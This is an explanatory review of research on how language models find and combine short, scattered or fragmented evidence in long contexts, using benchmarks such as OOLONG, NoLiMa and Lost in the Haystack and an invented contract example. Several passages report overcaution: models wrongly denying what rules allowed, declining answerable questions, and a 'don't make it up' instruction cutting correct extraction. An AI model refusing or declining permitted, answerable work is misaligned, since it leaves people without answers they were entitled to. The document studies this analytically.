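# How reliably language models combine scattered evidence, and why short or fragmented facts get missed

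## What does it mean to aggregate evidence, and where does an agent do it?

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes more text, one token at a time. A token is a short word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) puts English prose at about 1.33 tokens per word. A model's context is all the text it can draw on when it produces its next token, including the instructions, the user's question, any documents and the model's own earlier output. The context window is the maximum size of the context. The paper lists current models with windows of between 200,000 and 1.05 million tokens, and *War and Peace* is about 753,000 tokens long.

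A firm's contracts and emails are normally not in a model's training data, so retrieval has to bring them into the context. A search program takes a query, picks the best-matching passages from a store of documents, and passes them to the model. An agent is a language model that works in steps and can call such tools itself. Belcak and colleagues describe the simplest agent loop, known as ReAct. The context begins with the task. The model writes one action, such as a search or a command to open a file. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the end of the context. The model then reads the whole context and writes the next action, and the loop repeats until the model submits an answer.

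Aggregation is the step in which the model turns the texts it is given into one answer or decision. *Lost in the Haystack* (Bianchi, Koretsky et al., 2025) describes it for systems in which several specialised agents each fetch documents from their own field. Usually one agent returns the document that contains the answer (the "gold" document), and the others return distractors, which are on the subject but do not contain the answer. The final model has to separate the gold document from the distractors. A single agent has the same task, because it accumulates search results that vary in usefulness. It also aggregates whenever it chooses its next search or summarises its work to date, since both draw on everything it has gathered so far.

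### A contract and one email

In an invented example, a manager asks an agent in December whether the firm may end a supply contract that month. The contract requires either side to give ninety days' notice, but an email from the supplier's account manager in the spring included the sentence "For this year only, you may end the contract in December without any notice." Assuming that such an exception binds the supplier, the right answer is yes, and those 14 words are enough to establish it.

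The agent searches the firm's files for the supplier's name and opens the contract, two amendments and a price schedule. It then searches the mailbox and opens a long thread. The context now holds about 20,000 tokens, which fits easily within any current model's limit. The exception accounts for about 19 of those tokens, less than a thousandth of the total. It is the gold evidence, meaning the text sufficient to answer correctly, and it is also short evidence because it takes up so little of the context. Everything else is distractor text. The ninety-day clause is a hard distractor because it is on the same subject as the question but points to the wrong answer.

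There are four places where the exception can drop out.

The agent may never fetch the email. If it searches the mailbox only for "termination", a keyword search will miss a message that contains "end" instead, and the agent will answer no based on a contract it has read correctly. This kind of error is called a retrieval gap. If the agent finds the email but still answers wrongly, the error is a utilization gap, no matter what happened to the sentence between retrieval and the answer.

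In between, the agent may also summarize its work. Long runs fill up the context, so many agents use compaction, in which the model writes a short account of its work so far and starts a fresh context from it. Belcak and colleagues point out that compaction always loses something. Their example is an agent that records coin tosses in a summary of fixed size. It must eventually lose some of the outcomes, and it will fail if asked for one of them. In the contract case, a line such as "supplier emails reviewed, notice period ninety days" would leave out any other details in the emails.

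Frequent compaction seems to do little damage on average. Across six sets of long tasks, Belcak and colleagues found that it changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points, and that of GPT 5.6 Sol by between −3.3 and +4.4. But an average over many tasks can hide the loss of one sentence whose importance was not obvious at the time of the summary. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) examines what happens when the agent's memory has lost the needed detail and kept an outdated value. Frontier models (the strongest of their time) declined to answer when they could reply in free text. When the interface required a number and offered no way to decline, they gave the outdated value 72 to 100% of the time. An agent that has to fill in a yes-or-no field probably faces much the same problem.

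The sentence can also be in the context, complete and legible, and still not affect the answer. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), six frontier models scored near the maximum, within 6.5 points of one another, when given clean documents that contained the answer. All six were less accurate when the same kind of evidence was buried in other material.

The model may also find and quote the sentence but still get the answer wrong, perhaps because it treats the ninety-day clause as the stronger of the two. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a closely related test, in which frontier models applied rules with chains of exceptions. In the first round, every error was on the cautious side, with models denying people things that the rules allowed. Harder cases added later produced some errors in the other direction. A mistaken "no, you must give notice" would fit the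 first-round pattern.

All four failures look alike to the manager, because each produces a fluent, confident "no", probably with a correct citation of the notice clause.

### Three kinds of question

*Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues, 2024) argues that input length is a poor guide to the difficulty of a long-context task, and proposes two other measures. Scope is how much of the text the answer depends on. Dispersion is how hard that text is to find, and it increases when the text is obscurely worded, thinly scattered or given only once. The paper illustrates these measures with the Wikipedia article on New York City. Finding the city's population takes one snippet, so scope is small and dispersion is low. Counting the syllables in the article takes the entire text but no searching, so scope is large and dispersion is still low. Working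 out whether the mayor took office before or after Hurricane Sandy takes at least two separate passages, so dispersion is higher while scope stays small.

The contract question above depends on one short fact amid other text. The task would be different if the account manager had written that a late October delivery would allow the firm to leave in December. To answer, the agent would then need all three of the email, the due date from a delivery schedule and the arrival date from a warehouse note. This is fragmented evidence, meaning gold evidence that lies in several separate places, all of which are needed. It is common in legal text because clauses depend on definitions and schedules elsewhere. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a data set for legal search across such cross-references, rates its own questions as high in dispersion but not high in scope. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a set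 of long-context tests, includes a bare version of the same problem. Statements such as "X1 = 12345", "X2 = X1" and "X3 = X2" are scattered through filler text, and the model must list every name that ends up with the value 12345.

Now suppose that the contract lets the firm leave if more than 5% of the year's 400 deliveries came late. Nearly every line of the delivery log counts, and no line stands out as the one to find. If 21 deliveries were late, the answer is yes; an agent that overlooks a single one arrives at exactly 5% and answers no. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *OOLONG*, wrote questions of this type, in which each item is easy to judge by itself and the work lies in judging all of them and counting up. Most models scored below 50% on contexts of 128,000 tokens. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) still counts *OOLONG* among the tests that frontier models have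 not yet saturated, while it describes *RULER* as largely saturated for them. (Both Hsieh and colleagues and Bertsch and colleagues keep the word "aggregation" for counting and totalling. Bianchi and colleagues' sense is wider, and it is the one that fits what agents do.)

A small, easily missed change in a question can turn a search for one item into a check of everything. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, gave models a list of made-up words about 128,000 tokens long, containing exactly one run of five neighbouring words that met certain spelling conditions. They asked for any such run in one version and all such runs in the other. The correct answer was the same, but most models did much worse when asked for all runs, though Opus 4.6 did much better. The manager's question also can require a full check, because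 the agent can answer yes after finding one sentence but can only justify a no by going through everything and finding no exception.

### The needle test and "lost in the middle"

Two pieces of work from 2023 shaped researchers' early thinking about aggregating evidence, and both concerned the simplest case, a single fact in a single place.

In *Lost in the Middle* (July 2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The others were hard distractors, the passages without the answer that a search system rated most relevant. The researchers then changed only the position of the answer passage. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, high when the passage was at the very beginning or end and lower when it was in the middle. A change in accuracy caused only by the position of the evidence is called a position effect.

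GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it saw only the passage containing the answer, which is its gold-only score. With no passages, relying on what it had learned in training, it answered 56.1%. It scored even lower when it was given 20 or 30 passages with the answer in the worst position. Aggregation loss is the gold-only score minus the accuracy when other text surrounds the same evidence, and here it exceeded 32 points. The passages were at most 100 tokens each, so the full set came to about 3,000 tokens, a fraction of the contract file. A larger context window didn't help, since the standard and extended versions of a model performed almost identically on text that fit in both.

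The needle-in-a-haystack test followed in November. Gregory Kamradt inserted a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco (eat a sandwich in Dolores Park) into a long text made up of Paul Graham's essays on startups, and asked the model about it. He varied the length of the text and the depth of the sentence, and plotted the results on a coloured grid. According to his slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, GPT-4 became less accurate in long texts when the sentence was between 10% and 50% of the way down. Claude 2.1, tested on a finer grid of lengths and depths that reached 200,000 tokens, got steadily worse as the text grew.

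Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* gave another explanation for the Claude result. The company had trained the model not to answer when a document gave too little support, and a remark about sandwiches in the middle of essays on startups looks like poor support. Claude 2.1 answered correctly when asked about a sentence that was originally part of one of the essays, wherever that essay appeared in the context. Anthropic then began the model's reply with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", and the score on the original test rose from 27% to 98%. In many of the cases where the model seemed to have missed the sentence, it had evidently found it but not used it to answer.

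Models soon came close to perfect scores on the needle test, and doubts about the test grew. In 2024 Hsieh and colleagues said it measures "only a superficial form of long-context understanding". Almost all of the 17 models they tried did nearly perfectly on the plain needle task, but only half still performed well at 32,000 tokens across their wider set of tests. One weakness is that the needle shares words with the question ("San Francisco", "best thing to do"), so a model can often find it by matching words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) removed this overlap. One of its questions asks which character has been to Helsinki, but the needle says only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

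The haystack also made the test too easy, because a sentence about sandwiches stands out among essays on startups. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a report from a company that sells a retrieval database, covers 18 models and distinguishes irrelevant text from text that nearly answers the question. Adding even one near-answer lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. The ninety-day clause is a near-answer of this kind.

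The U-shaped curve no longer describes models in general. Chroma tried 11 needle positions and found no notable difference between them. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that the effect of position depended heavily on the model and the filler. With solved maths problems as filler in a context of 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash answered 96% of school maths questions placed at the end and 8% of those placed in the middle. The gap vanished when the filler was news and encyclopedia prose. Three of the four newer models they tested stayed within six points with solved problems as filler, but all four lost between 16 and 56 points when the filler was unanswered questions. Zhang and colleagues concede that this loss may be due less to position than to models answering the wrong question. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks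 at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that where a position effect remains, the end nearest the question is usually the stronger one, though it also reports an exception.

Developers have largely stopped featuring the needle test and *RULER*. Zhang and colleagues found neither in the main results tables of four recent flagship releases, where coding and agent tasks appear instead. Those scores reflect many abilities at once, so they don't show whether a model would notice the account manager's sentence. Kamradt's grid tested this directly, but with a needle of fixed length, and Bianchi and colleagues have since found that the needle's length also affects results.

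## Do models miss a fact more often when it is stated briefly?

Bianchi and colleagues tested this in *Lost in the Haystack* by keeping the question and the distractors fixed and varying how much text came with the answer. Every model they tested was less accurate when that text was shorter, on all three question sets. It is harder to say how much of the drop is due to length itself.

### The experiment

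The questions came from three existing collections: CARDBiomedBench (biomedical research), Natural Questions (general knowledge) and NuminaMath1.5 (mathematics problems). Each question had a small, a medium and a large gold text, and each larger text contained the smaller one. For example, every problem in NuminaMath1.5 comes with a final answer, a written solution and a long chain of reasoning by the model DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers trimmed to its last 5,000 tokens.

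They surrounded the gold text with about 20,000 tokens of distractors. For the biomedical questions, the distractors came from a real multi-agent retrieval system. For the other two collections, they imitated such a system, using texts from other problems for the mathematics questions. They moved the gold text through five or six evenly spaced positions, from the start of the documents to the end, and tested seven models on every combination of size and position: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and three Llama models of very different sizes.

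In three control runs, the models saw only the question (closed-book), the question with the distractors, or the question with the gold text. They did poorly without the gold text, so they could not have relied much on memory or on stray clues in the distractors. Closed-book scores were higher on Natural Questions, as expected for general knowledge. Bianchi and colleagues describe the gold-only scores as near perfect for every size of gold text. That fits the biomedical set, but on Natural Questions the gold-only scores were only 70 to 86%, so the distractors may not have caused many of the wrong answers there.

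On the biomedical set, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 48% of questions correctly with small gold text, 62% with medium and 73% with large. The table compares the small and large results with the gold-only score for three of the models. The last two columns give the aggregation loss in percentage points.

| Model | Small gold text | Large gold text | Gold only | Loss with small text | Loss with large text |
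| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48% | 73% | 96% | 48 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 98% | 100% | 23 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 92% | 100% | 26 | 8 |

Bianchi and colleagues write that when the gold text is long, models score close to what they get from the gold text alone. This is true of GPT-4o and roughly true of Llama, but Gemini still lost 23 points with the longest gold text, as much as GPT-4o lost with the shortest.

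### Short text at the start of the context

Accuracy also depended heavily on the position of the gold text, which these averages don't show. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 94% of the biomedical questions correctly when the small gold text was at the start of the documents, but only 33% when it was near the end. With large gold text, accuracy fell from 84% to 65%.

When the fact came first, the model did ten points better with the small text than with the large one. The overall 48% is an average over five positions, so the other four averaged about 37%, against about 70% for the large text. For this model, brevity did a great deal of harm, but only when the fact didn't come first. The same pattern appears often in the biomedical and mathematics results. On the mathematics problems, Gemini's best and worst positions were 72 points apart with small gold text and 20 points apart with large. Position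 mattered less on Natural Questions, probably because the questions were easier and the models already knew many of the answers.

In the biomedical and general-knowledge prompts the question came before the documents, so the first document was also the one nearest the question. Where newer models show a position effect, they usually do better with evidence at the end nearest the question, and the advantage of early evidence here may partly be the same thing. It can't be the whole explanation. The mathematics prompt gave the question both before and after the documents, and small gold text still tended to do best at the start. (The second copy was a necessity. Without it, every model did extremely badly in every configuration.)

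The order of the prompt matters for agents because their contexts also begin with the task. A short email that an agent fetches late will be far from the question, which is where models did worst with short texts. The comparison is loose, since an agent also writes its own text between results and may restate the task there.

### How much of this is length?

In two of the three sets, the small gold text was just the answer, so models may have overlooked it because it was short or because nothing in it showed what it was about. The mathematics set helps separate these explanations. The researchers embedded each text in a sentence of the form "The answer to [question] is ...", so even the smallest gold text included the full problem beside the result. They also asked only for the final answer, which left the model no room for working. The model only had to find the right line and copy from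 it. Vagueness can't explain why Gemini did that much less reliably when the line was in some positions than in others.

Repetition is a more serious worry. A worked solution or chain of reasoning often states its result more than once, so a model given the larger text may have several chances to find the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that a second copy can make a big difference when they tested nine models on maths questions buried in filler. Adding a copy of the target question at the end of an 8,000-token context brought every model's accuracy on the buried questions to within four points of its accuracy on questions placed at the end.

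Because the distractors stayed the same, a longer gold text also took up a larger share of the context, which Bianchi and colleagues list among the limitations of their first version. They did run Gemini 2.0 Flash on the mathematics problems with 5, 10 and 15 distractors, or roughly 25,000, 50,000 and 75,000 tokens, and the gap between small and large gold texts persisted throughout. But this doesn't separate the effect of length from that of share, because the large text with the most distractors still had a far bigger share than the small text with the fewest. A 5,000-token gold text among 75,000 tokens of distractors is about 6% of the total, whereas a 100-token text among 25,000 is 0.4%.

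A revised version of the paper addresses both objections. It covers eleven models, including recent reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), and more than 150,000 runs. Bianchi and colleagues report that the effect persists after controlling for repeated answer tokens and the ratio of gold to distractor text, as well as position, the volume of distractors and subject area. They call gold size "a decisive, independent predictor of success". These results make it hard to attribute the whole effect to repetition or the share of gold text.

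The researchers did not control for refusals. They told the models to use only the documents and to say so if these did not contain an answer. A model that finds a bare "42" among long worked solutions might reasonably treat it as poor support, much as Claude 2.1 did with the sentence about sandwiches. The accuracy scores count "I don't know" as a failure, just like a wrong answer, although the two are very different for someone relying on the model. The gold-only control only partly addresses this, because it shows that models accept a bare answer when they see nothing else, but they may be less likely to accept one that stands next to fuller documents.

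Each question also had a single gold document, so the experiment tested short evidence but did not directly measure the effect of fragmented evidence. The paper presents its findings as a warning for agents that integrate scattered information, which is a reasonable extrapolation but goes beyond what the researchers tested.

No one seems to have repeated the experiment on the frontier models of late 2026. Those models are much stronger than GPT-4o and would probably score higher than the models in the table. But the underlying problem remains, since six frontier models tested in 2026 still lost accuracy when the evidence was surrounded by other material.

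### Holding the share constant

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment, reported in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, that kept the gold snippet's share of the material fixed. They used SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are short spans of text in a passage. They cut all the passages to the same length and gave the model one gold snippet among 19 distractors, so the gold snippet was about a twentieth of the material however long the snippets were.

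With 50-word snippets, the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 51.5% of the questions exactly right when given only the gold snippet, and 22.0% when given all twenty. With 80-word snippets, it answered 31.0% and 29.5% exactly right. The drop from adding the other snippets shrank from 29.5 points to 1.5, even though the total context was longer.

Much of that difference comes from the starting point. Repantis and colleagues centred the 50-word gold snippets on the answer, which made them unusually easy to read alone, so they compare conditions only within one snippet length. This objection applies less to the scores with all twenty snippets, where the longer snippets were ahead by 7.5 points, a modest advantage in one very small model. Still, the pattern is consistent with the results of Bianchi and colleagues, who also found that briefer text was easier to use when it appeared alone.

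The experiment mainly tested whether distractors do harm by taking up space or by resembling the answer. The 19 distractors were the passages that a keyword search ranked highest for the question, excluding any that contained the answer. A second condition replaced 15 of these with passages of the same length from far down the ranking. With 50-word snippets, the share of Qwen's outputs that contained the right answer rose by 9 percentage points, and its F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, rose from 0.387 to 0.455. With 80-word snippets, F1 rose by only 0.020 and exact answers did not improve.

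Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer snippets keep more of the text that supports the answer, so the model is less likely to confuse the gold snippet with similar ones. If so, models miss brief facts partly because such facts contain little to distinguish them from other text on the same subject. But resemblance was only part of the problem. Phi-2, another small model, fell from 52.5% to 24.5% exact answers when the 19 close matches surrounded the gold snippet, and replacing 15 of them recovered only 6 of the 28 percentage points. The four remaining close matches may account for some of the rest, and the amount of text for some more.

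Models benefit less from the same evidence as the context around it grows. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) measures how much of the benefit of the gold evidence a model keeps when that evidence sits inside a longer text, where a score of 1 means all of it. Qwen3-14B's score fell from 0.98 to 0.15 as the context grew to 32,000 tokens, but stayed close to 1 at every length when the model received a compact selection of retrieved passages instead. The other two models' scores also fell sharply with the full context, and the position of the evidence affected all three. One of them, Gemma3-12B, kept only about 0.84 of the benefit even with the compact selection, so finding the evidence was not its only difficulty.

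### When more evidence makes a question harder

*Beyond Context Length* (2026) seems at first to contradict these findings. It measures how much scores fall within a task between contexts at the 25th and 75th percentiles of length. Scores fell by 0.75 points where the needed evidence took up little of the text and by 1.64 points where it took up a lot. The pattern held when the researchers measured evidence in tokens instead of as a share of the text. The direction was the same in all four models, though for some individual models the difference could be due to chance.

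The two results differ in how much of the gold text the model needs to answer the question. In *Beyond Context Length*, a question with broad evidence requires all of that evidence, so the model has more to find and can miss more. In the experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, the question requires the same single fact each time, and the additional gold text supports or repeats it. A longer gold text should make a question harder in the first case and easier in the second, so its length is a poor guide to difficulty unless one also knows how much of it the answer requires.

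In the contract example, the supplier's email thread is long, but most of it may be about pallets and invoices. The exception takes up one sentence, and nothing else in the thread supports it, so it is probably closer to Bianchi and colleagues' small gold texts than to their large ones. Their experiment doesn't settle this, because their small texts stood alone and their large texts were relevant throughout.

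### Brief facts in different words

Brevity alone evidently does not make models miss a fact. Kamradt's sentence about the sandwich was also brief, but its wording matched the question and it stood out from the essays around it.

The needles in *NoLiMa*, like the one about the Kiasma museum, are also brief but lack the shared words. Models did well on them in contexts of under 1,000 tokens, so they could connect the needle to the question. Modarressi and colleagues found that at 32,000 tokens, 11 models scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts, even though the needles and the knowledge they called for were the same. Models with built-in reasoning also struggled, as did models prompted to reason step by step.

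Wording might also explain part of the size effect, because a longer gold text on the right subject will usually contain more of the question's words. But every gold text in Bianchi and colleagues' mathematics set included the question itself, which is evidence against wording as the full explanation. Short length and wording that differs from the question seem to be separate handicaps, and a real message can easily have both. If the account manager had written "We won't hold you to the ninety days this time", the message would have been ten words long and mentioned neither the contract nor December. The phrase it shares with the rest of the file, "ninety days", comes from the clause that points to the wrong answer.

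*Logic Haystacks* (Sileo, 2026) tests models on texts in which the evidence is no shorter than the sentences around it and doesn't stand out from them. The texts were generated in simplified English and ran to as many as 2,048 sentences, or about 25,000 tokens. The model had to pick out the evidence for a contradiction. Each sentence had a logical formula behind it, which made it possible to prove that the distractors had no bearing on the answer. Performance was already breaking down at 128 sentences, which is only about 1,600 tokens at the same average length.

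Wrong answers often come from the neighbouring text. In the first five models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76% of the errors on questions in the middle of the context matched the filler around the question, compared with 22% for questions at the end. Models would produce this pattern if they confused the right passage with similar ones nearby. These figures don't show how the models divide their attention among passages.

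### Short and long needles in *U-NIAH*

In *U-NIAH*, Xiong, Gao and colleagues (2025) also planted facts of different lengths. They invented a school of magic, Starlight Academy, so that no model could know the answers from training. The short facts were single sentences of 50 to 100 tokens, and the long ones were passages of four or five sentences, totalling 400 to 500 tokens. They tested ten models on contexts of between 1,000 and 128,000 tokens, and another model graded each answer on a scale from 1 to 10.

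Xiong and colleagues count the long needles in *U-NIAH* among the more challenging cases, in which even strong models got worse and less steady as the context grew. The long needles should have been easier if the results of Bianchi and colleagues carried over directly, but the questions differed too. A typical question for short needles asks for the seven colours of a potion, which the model can list. One for long needles asks what the academy's final trials involve, what each signifies and why people regard them as so comprehensive, which takes several points of explanation to answer. *U-NIAH* therefore can't show the effect of needle length alone, and it is not evidence against the size effect. Chroma makes a similar complaint about long-context tests generally, that the tasks themselves often become harder as the input gets longer.

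Xiong and colleagues tested four open models on the short facts, using a search step to select passages first, and excluded the runs in which the search had missed something. In the remaining errors, the model had been given all the facts. Sometimes it named the right ones but then declined to answer, or remarked that they had little to do with the rest of the text. This is more direct evidence than Bianchi and colleagues' accuracy scores that a model may find a short fact and still not rely on it.

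Every *U-NIAH* question had at least three needles, and the mix of errors changed with their number. When the answer consisted of three facts, 51% of the errors included something the model had invented. On a question about the compulsory courses for first-year students, which had fifteen, 86.9% of the errors were pure omissions, in which the model listed only real courses but left some out.

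## How well do models combine facts that are spread through a long text?

Models released in 2025 could usually answer a question that drew on a few documents, but they did much worse when the answer depended on hundreds or thousands of separate items. Much of the evidence comes from *OOLONG*, whose questions resemble the one about late deliveries.

### Thousands of easy judgements

Bertsch and colleagues made the synthetic half of *OOLONG* from ten existing collections of short texts labeled by category, such as text messages marked as spam or not spam and news stories sorted by topic. They filled the context with items from one collection, showing a date and a user number for each item but leaving out its category. The text messages average 57 tokens with these additions, so a context of 128,000 tokens holds about 2,000 of them. The simplest questions ask which category is most common or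 how many items belong to a particular category. Others cover only certain users, or ask whether a category became more common after a given date.

The researchers wanted each item to be easy to judge, so they chose categories they could easily apply themselves. They also discarded items that two modest models, GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick, both got wrong, which made up less than 1% of each collection.

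For questions with a numerical answer, the score is 0.75^|y − ŷ|, where y is the correct number and ŷ is the model's. A count that is off by one earns 0.75, off by two 0.56, and off by ten 0.06. This scoring is more lenient than the contract, since counting 20 late deliveries instead of 21 would earn 0.75 but give the manager the wrong answer.

In long contexts, though, the rule becomes strict, because it depends on the absolute error. A model whose total is 1% too low is off by one in a hundred items, but by twenty in 2,000, where it scores almost nothing. Some of the decline at greater lengths probably comes from this rule and not from worse reading. (Questions with a category, a date or a user as the answer have to match exactly at every length.)

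The other half of *OOLONG* uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours an episode. Fans have counted the dice rolls and spells in each episode by hand, and their counts supply the answers. Models could have learned these numbers in training, so Bertsch and colleagues asked three newer models 100 of the questions without the transcripts. The best single run got six right.

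The table gives scores in per cent for six of the models, with context lengths in tokens.

| Model | Short items, 8,000 | Short items, 32,000 | Short items, 128,000 | One episode, 55,000 | Three episodes, 175,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 82 | 62 | 65 | 54 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 76 | 46 | 59 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 56 | 48 | 51 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 57 | 25 | 60 | 47 |
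| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 47 | 23 | 46 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 48 | 21 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to score above 50% on the short items at 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than random guessing on the short items, although it was competitive on a single episode. These two odd results have little to do with how well the models read.

### Finding and adding up

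A model could fail on these questions because it misjudges some items, overlooks some, or loses count. To test the first explanation, Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct category beside every item and ran four models again. The models then only had to find the relevant lines and add them up. Scores rose by 0.79 to 10.9 points, which is small compared with what most models lose between short and long contexts. The gain also wasn't consistently larger in longer contexts, although it should have been if small misjudgements were adding up. It was no larger for GPT-5-nano than for GPT-5, so misjudging more items doesn't explain why the weaker model scored lower.

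A similar check tested whether errors on the transcripts came from missing background information, such as which spells count as "cantrips". Giving the models a list of spells or types of dice roll raised GPT-5's score on single episodes by 3.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.6.

Bertsch and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is identifying and aggregating the information. The experiment supports this but doesn't separate the two steps, because a model that skips every tenth line would look the same as one that reads every line but adds badly. The difference matters because ordinary software can do the addition without error, but only for the lines the model picks out.

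### More reasoning, and runs that end without an answer

Bertsch and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped models with such questions only in some cases. The reasoning versions of the open model Olmo scored well above the ordinary versions on the short items. GPT-5-nano gained from its "high" reasoning setting in short contexts, but beyond 64,000 tokens "high" and "low" differed little, and at 256,000 "high" was slightly worse. They suggest that more effort encourages a model to write down a category for every item, which is possible when its context has enough room left but not when there are thousands of items.

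Among inputs of the same length, Gemini 3 Pro was less accurate when it reasoned for longer. Harder questions probably produce both longer reasoning and more errors, so this doesn't show that the extra reasoning did harm.

Some models, including DeepSeek-R1, reasoned until they reached their output limit without giving an answer. In a sample of 2,400 DeepSeek-R1 outputs on the short items, 56% contained no answer, 76% stopped mid-sentence, and 27% included reasoning about whether the task was possible. DeepSeek-R1 tended to label every item before working out which ones mattered. The small reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored zero because it also ran out of output, while its ordinary version averaged 41%.

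Even among the stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned nothing for 64% of the questions about short items at 256,000 tokens, and Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45%. The input took up only a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's window. Gemini 3 Pro hit its limit much less often at 512,000 tokens, in about 12% of cases, and Bertsch and colleagues could not explain why.

GPT-5.2, by contrast, scored low because it often declined to answer. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right, or about 37% of all questions. GPT-5.2 attempted 32% and got 52.8% of those right, or about 17% of all questions. The newer model therefore looks much worse in the table, but it gave wrong answers to only 15% of all questions, against 46% for GPT-5. Someone who plans to act on the answers might well prefer GPT-5.2 despite its lower score.

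The scores in *OOLONG* therefore mix wrong totals, refusals and outputs that hit a length limit. A wrong total is harder to notice than a missing answer, because a total that is off by twenty looks just like a correct one.

### Ten facts in a long novel

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, used ten relevant items, compared with thousands in *OOLONG*, and varied their positions in the text. They shortened Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, which is about two million tokens long, to the length they wanted by summarising passages. They then inserted invented facts about its characters, so that a model couldn't know the answers from training. Each quiz had thirty questions. Ten asked for a fact that the text stated outright (extraction), ten asked for a conclusion that followed from the facts (inference), and ten asked about things the text never mentioned, where the right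 response was to say so (faithfulness).

The four models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, all fairly cheap and the kind that firms use in bulk. In the first experiment, the researchers put all the facts in one paragraph and placed it at ten depths for each of ten context lengths. In the second, they filled each model's context window and scattered the ten facts according to nine distributions. One distribution spread the facts evenly, while others bunched them near the start, near the end, in the middle, at both edges or in two clumps.

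Gemini and DeepSeek did well throughout, while GPT-5 mini and Haiku had severe failures. The table gives extraction scores at full length with an ordinary prompt. The first column of scores averages ten quizzes, one per depth, and the second comes from a single quiz.

| Model | Context length | Facts in one paragraph | Facts spread evenly | Mean of all nine distributions | Worst distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
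| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 99% | 90% | 81% | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 89% | 100% | 72% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 68% | 30% | 34% | 0% |

The table is a poor guide to which model is best because the models were given very different amounts of text. DeepSeek's context window, for example, was an eighth the size of Gemini's.

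### The price of "don't make it up"

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili ran every quiz a second time with an extra instruction to answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was missing and to make no assumptions. The instruction ended with "Don't make it up." Firms often add instructions like this to stop a model from inventing things.

When the facts were in one paragraph and the context window was full, the instruction cut GPT-5 mini's extraction score from 89% to 72% and its inference score from 88% to 68%. The facts were in the context in every case, so these are utilization gaps. The researchers call the loss a "safety tax". The model also invented much less, and its faithfulness score rose from 73% to 90%, a gain as large as the drop in extraction.

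Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on the job and on how many of the questions have answers. The manager who asks about the contract would be worse off if the agent wrongly reported no exception or made one up. The quiz had two questions with an answer for every one without, and an agent that mostly looks for things that exist would lose more from the instruction than it gained.

The same instruction caused a large drop in extraction for only one of the four models, GPT-5 mini. At full length, Gemini and DeepSeek lost two points each, and Haiku lost one. Even GPT-5 mini lost only about six points on average over all lengths. Its loss was larger when the facts were scattered, with its mean extraction score across the nine distributions falling from 72% to 49%.

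Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also warn that a faithfulness score can mislead by itself, because a model that declines every question gets 100%. Claude 2.1 had trouble with the sandwich sentence because it was trained to be cautious, but a prompt can evidently also make a model decline questions it would otherwise have answered.

### Does scattering the facts cause the collapse?

GPT-5 mini's fall to 0%, the most dramatic result in the study, looks like an effect of where the facts were placed in the novel. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call it "distributional collapse", which they define as a loss of performance caused by the facts being dispersed. But the model extracted all ten facts when they were spread evenly through the novel, and all ten when they were placed at its beginning and end, as far apart as possible. It extracted none when most of them were clustered around the middle in a Lorentzian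 distribution, and six when they followed a normal distribution, also centred on the middle. In the first experiment, too, its accuracy dipped to about 80% when the paragraph was exactly halfway through.

The 0% also comes from very little data. Each combination of distribution and prompt had one quiz, which the model answered in a single output. The researchers compared the ten right answers for the edges with the ten wrong ones for the middle, and calculated that chance would produce such a difference about once in 100,000 times. But the calculation treats the ten answers in each quiz as independent, even though they came from one output about one text. The two quizzes compared were also among the best and the worst of the nine.

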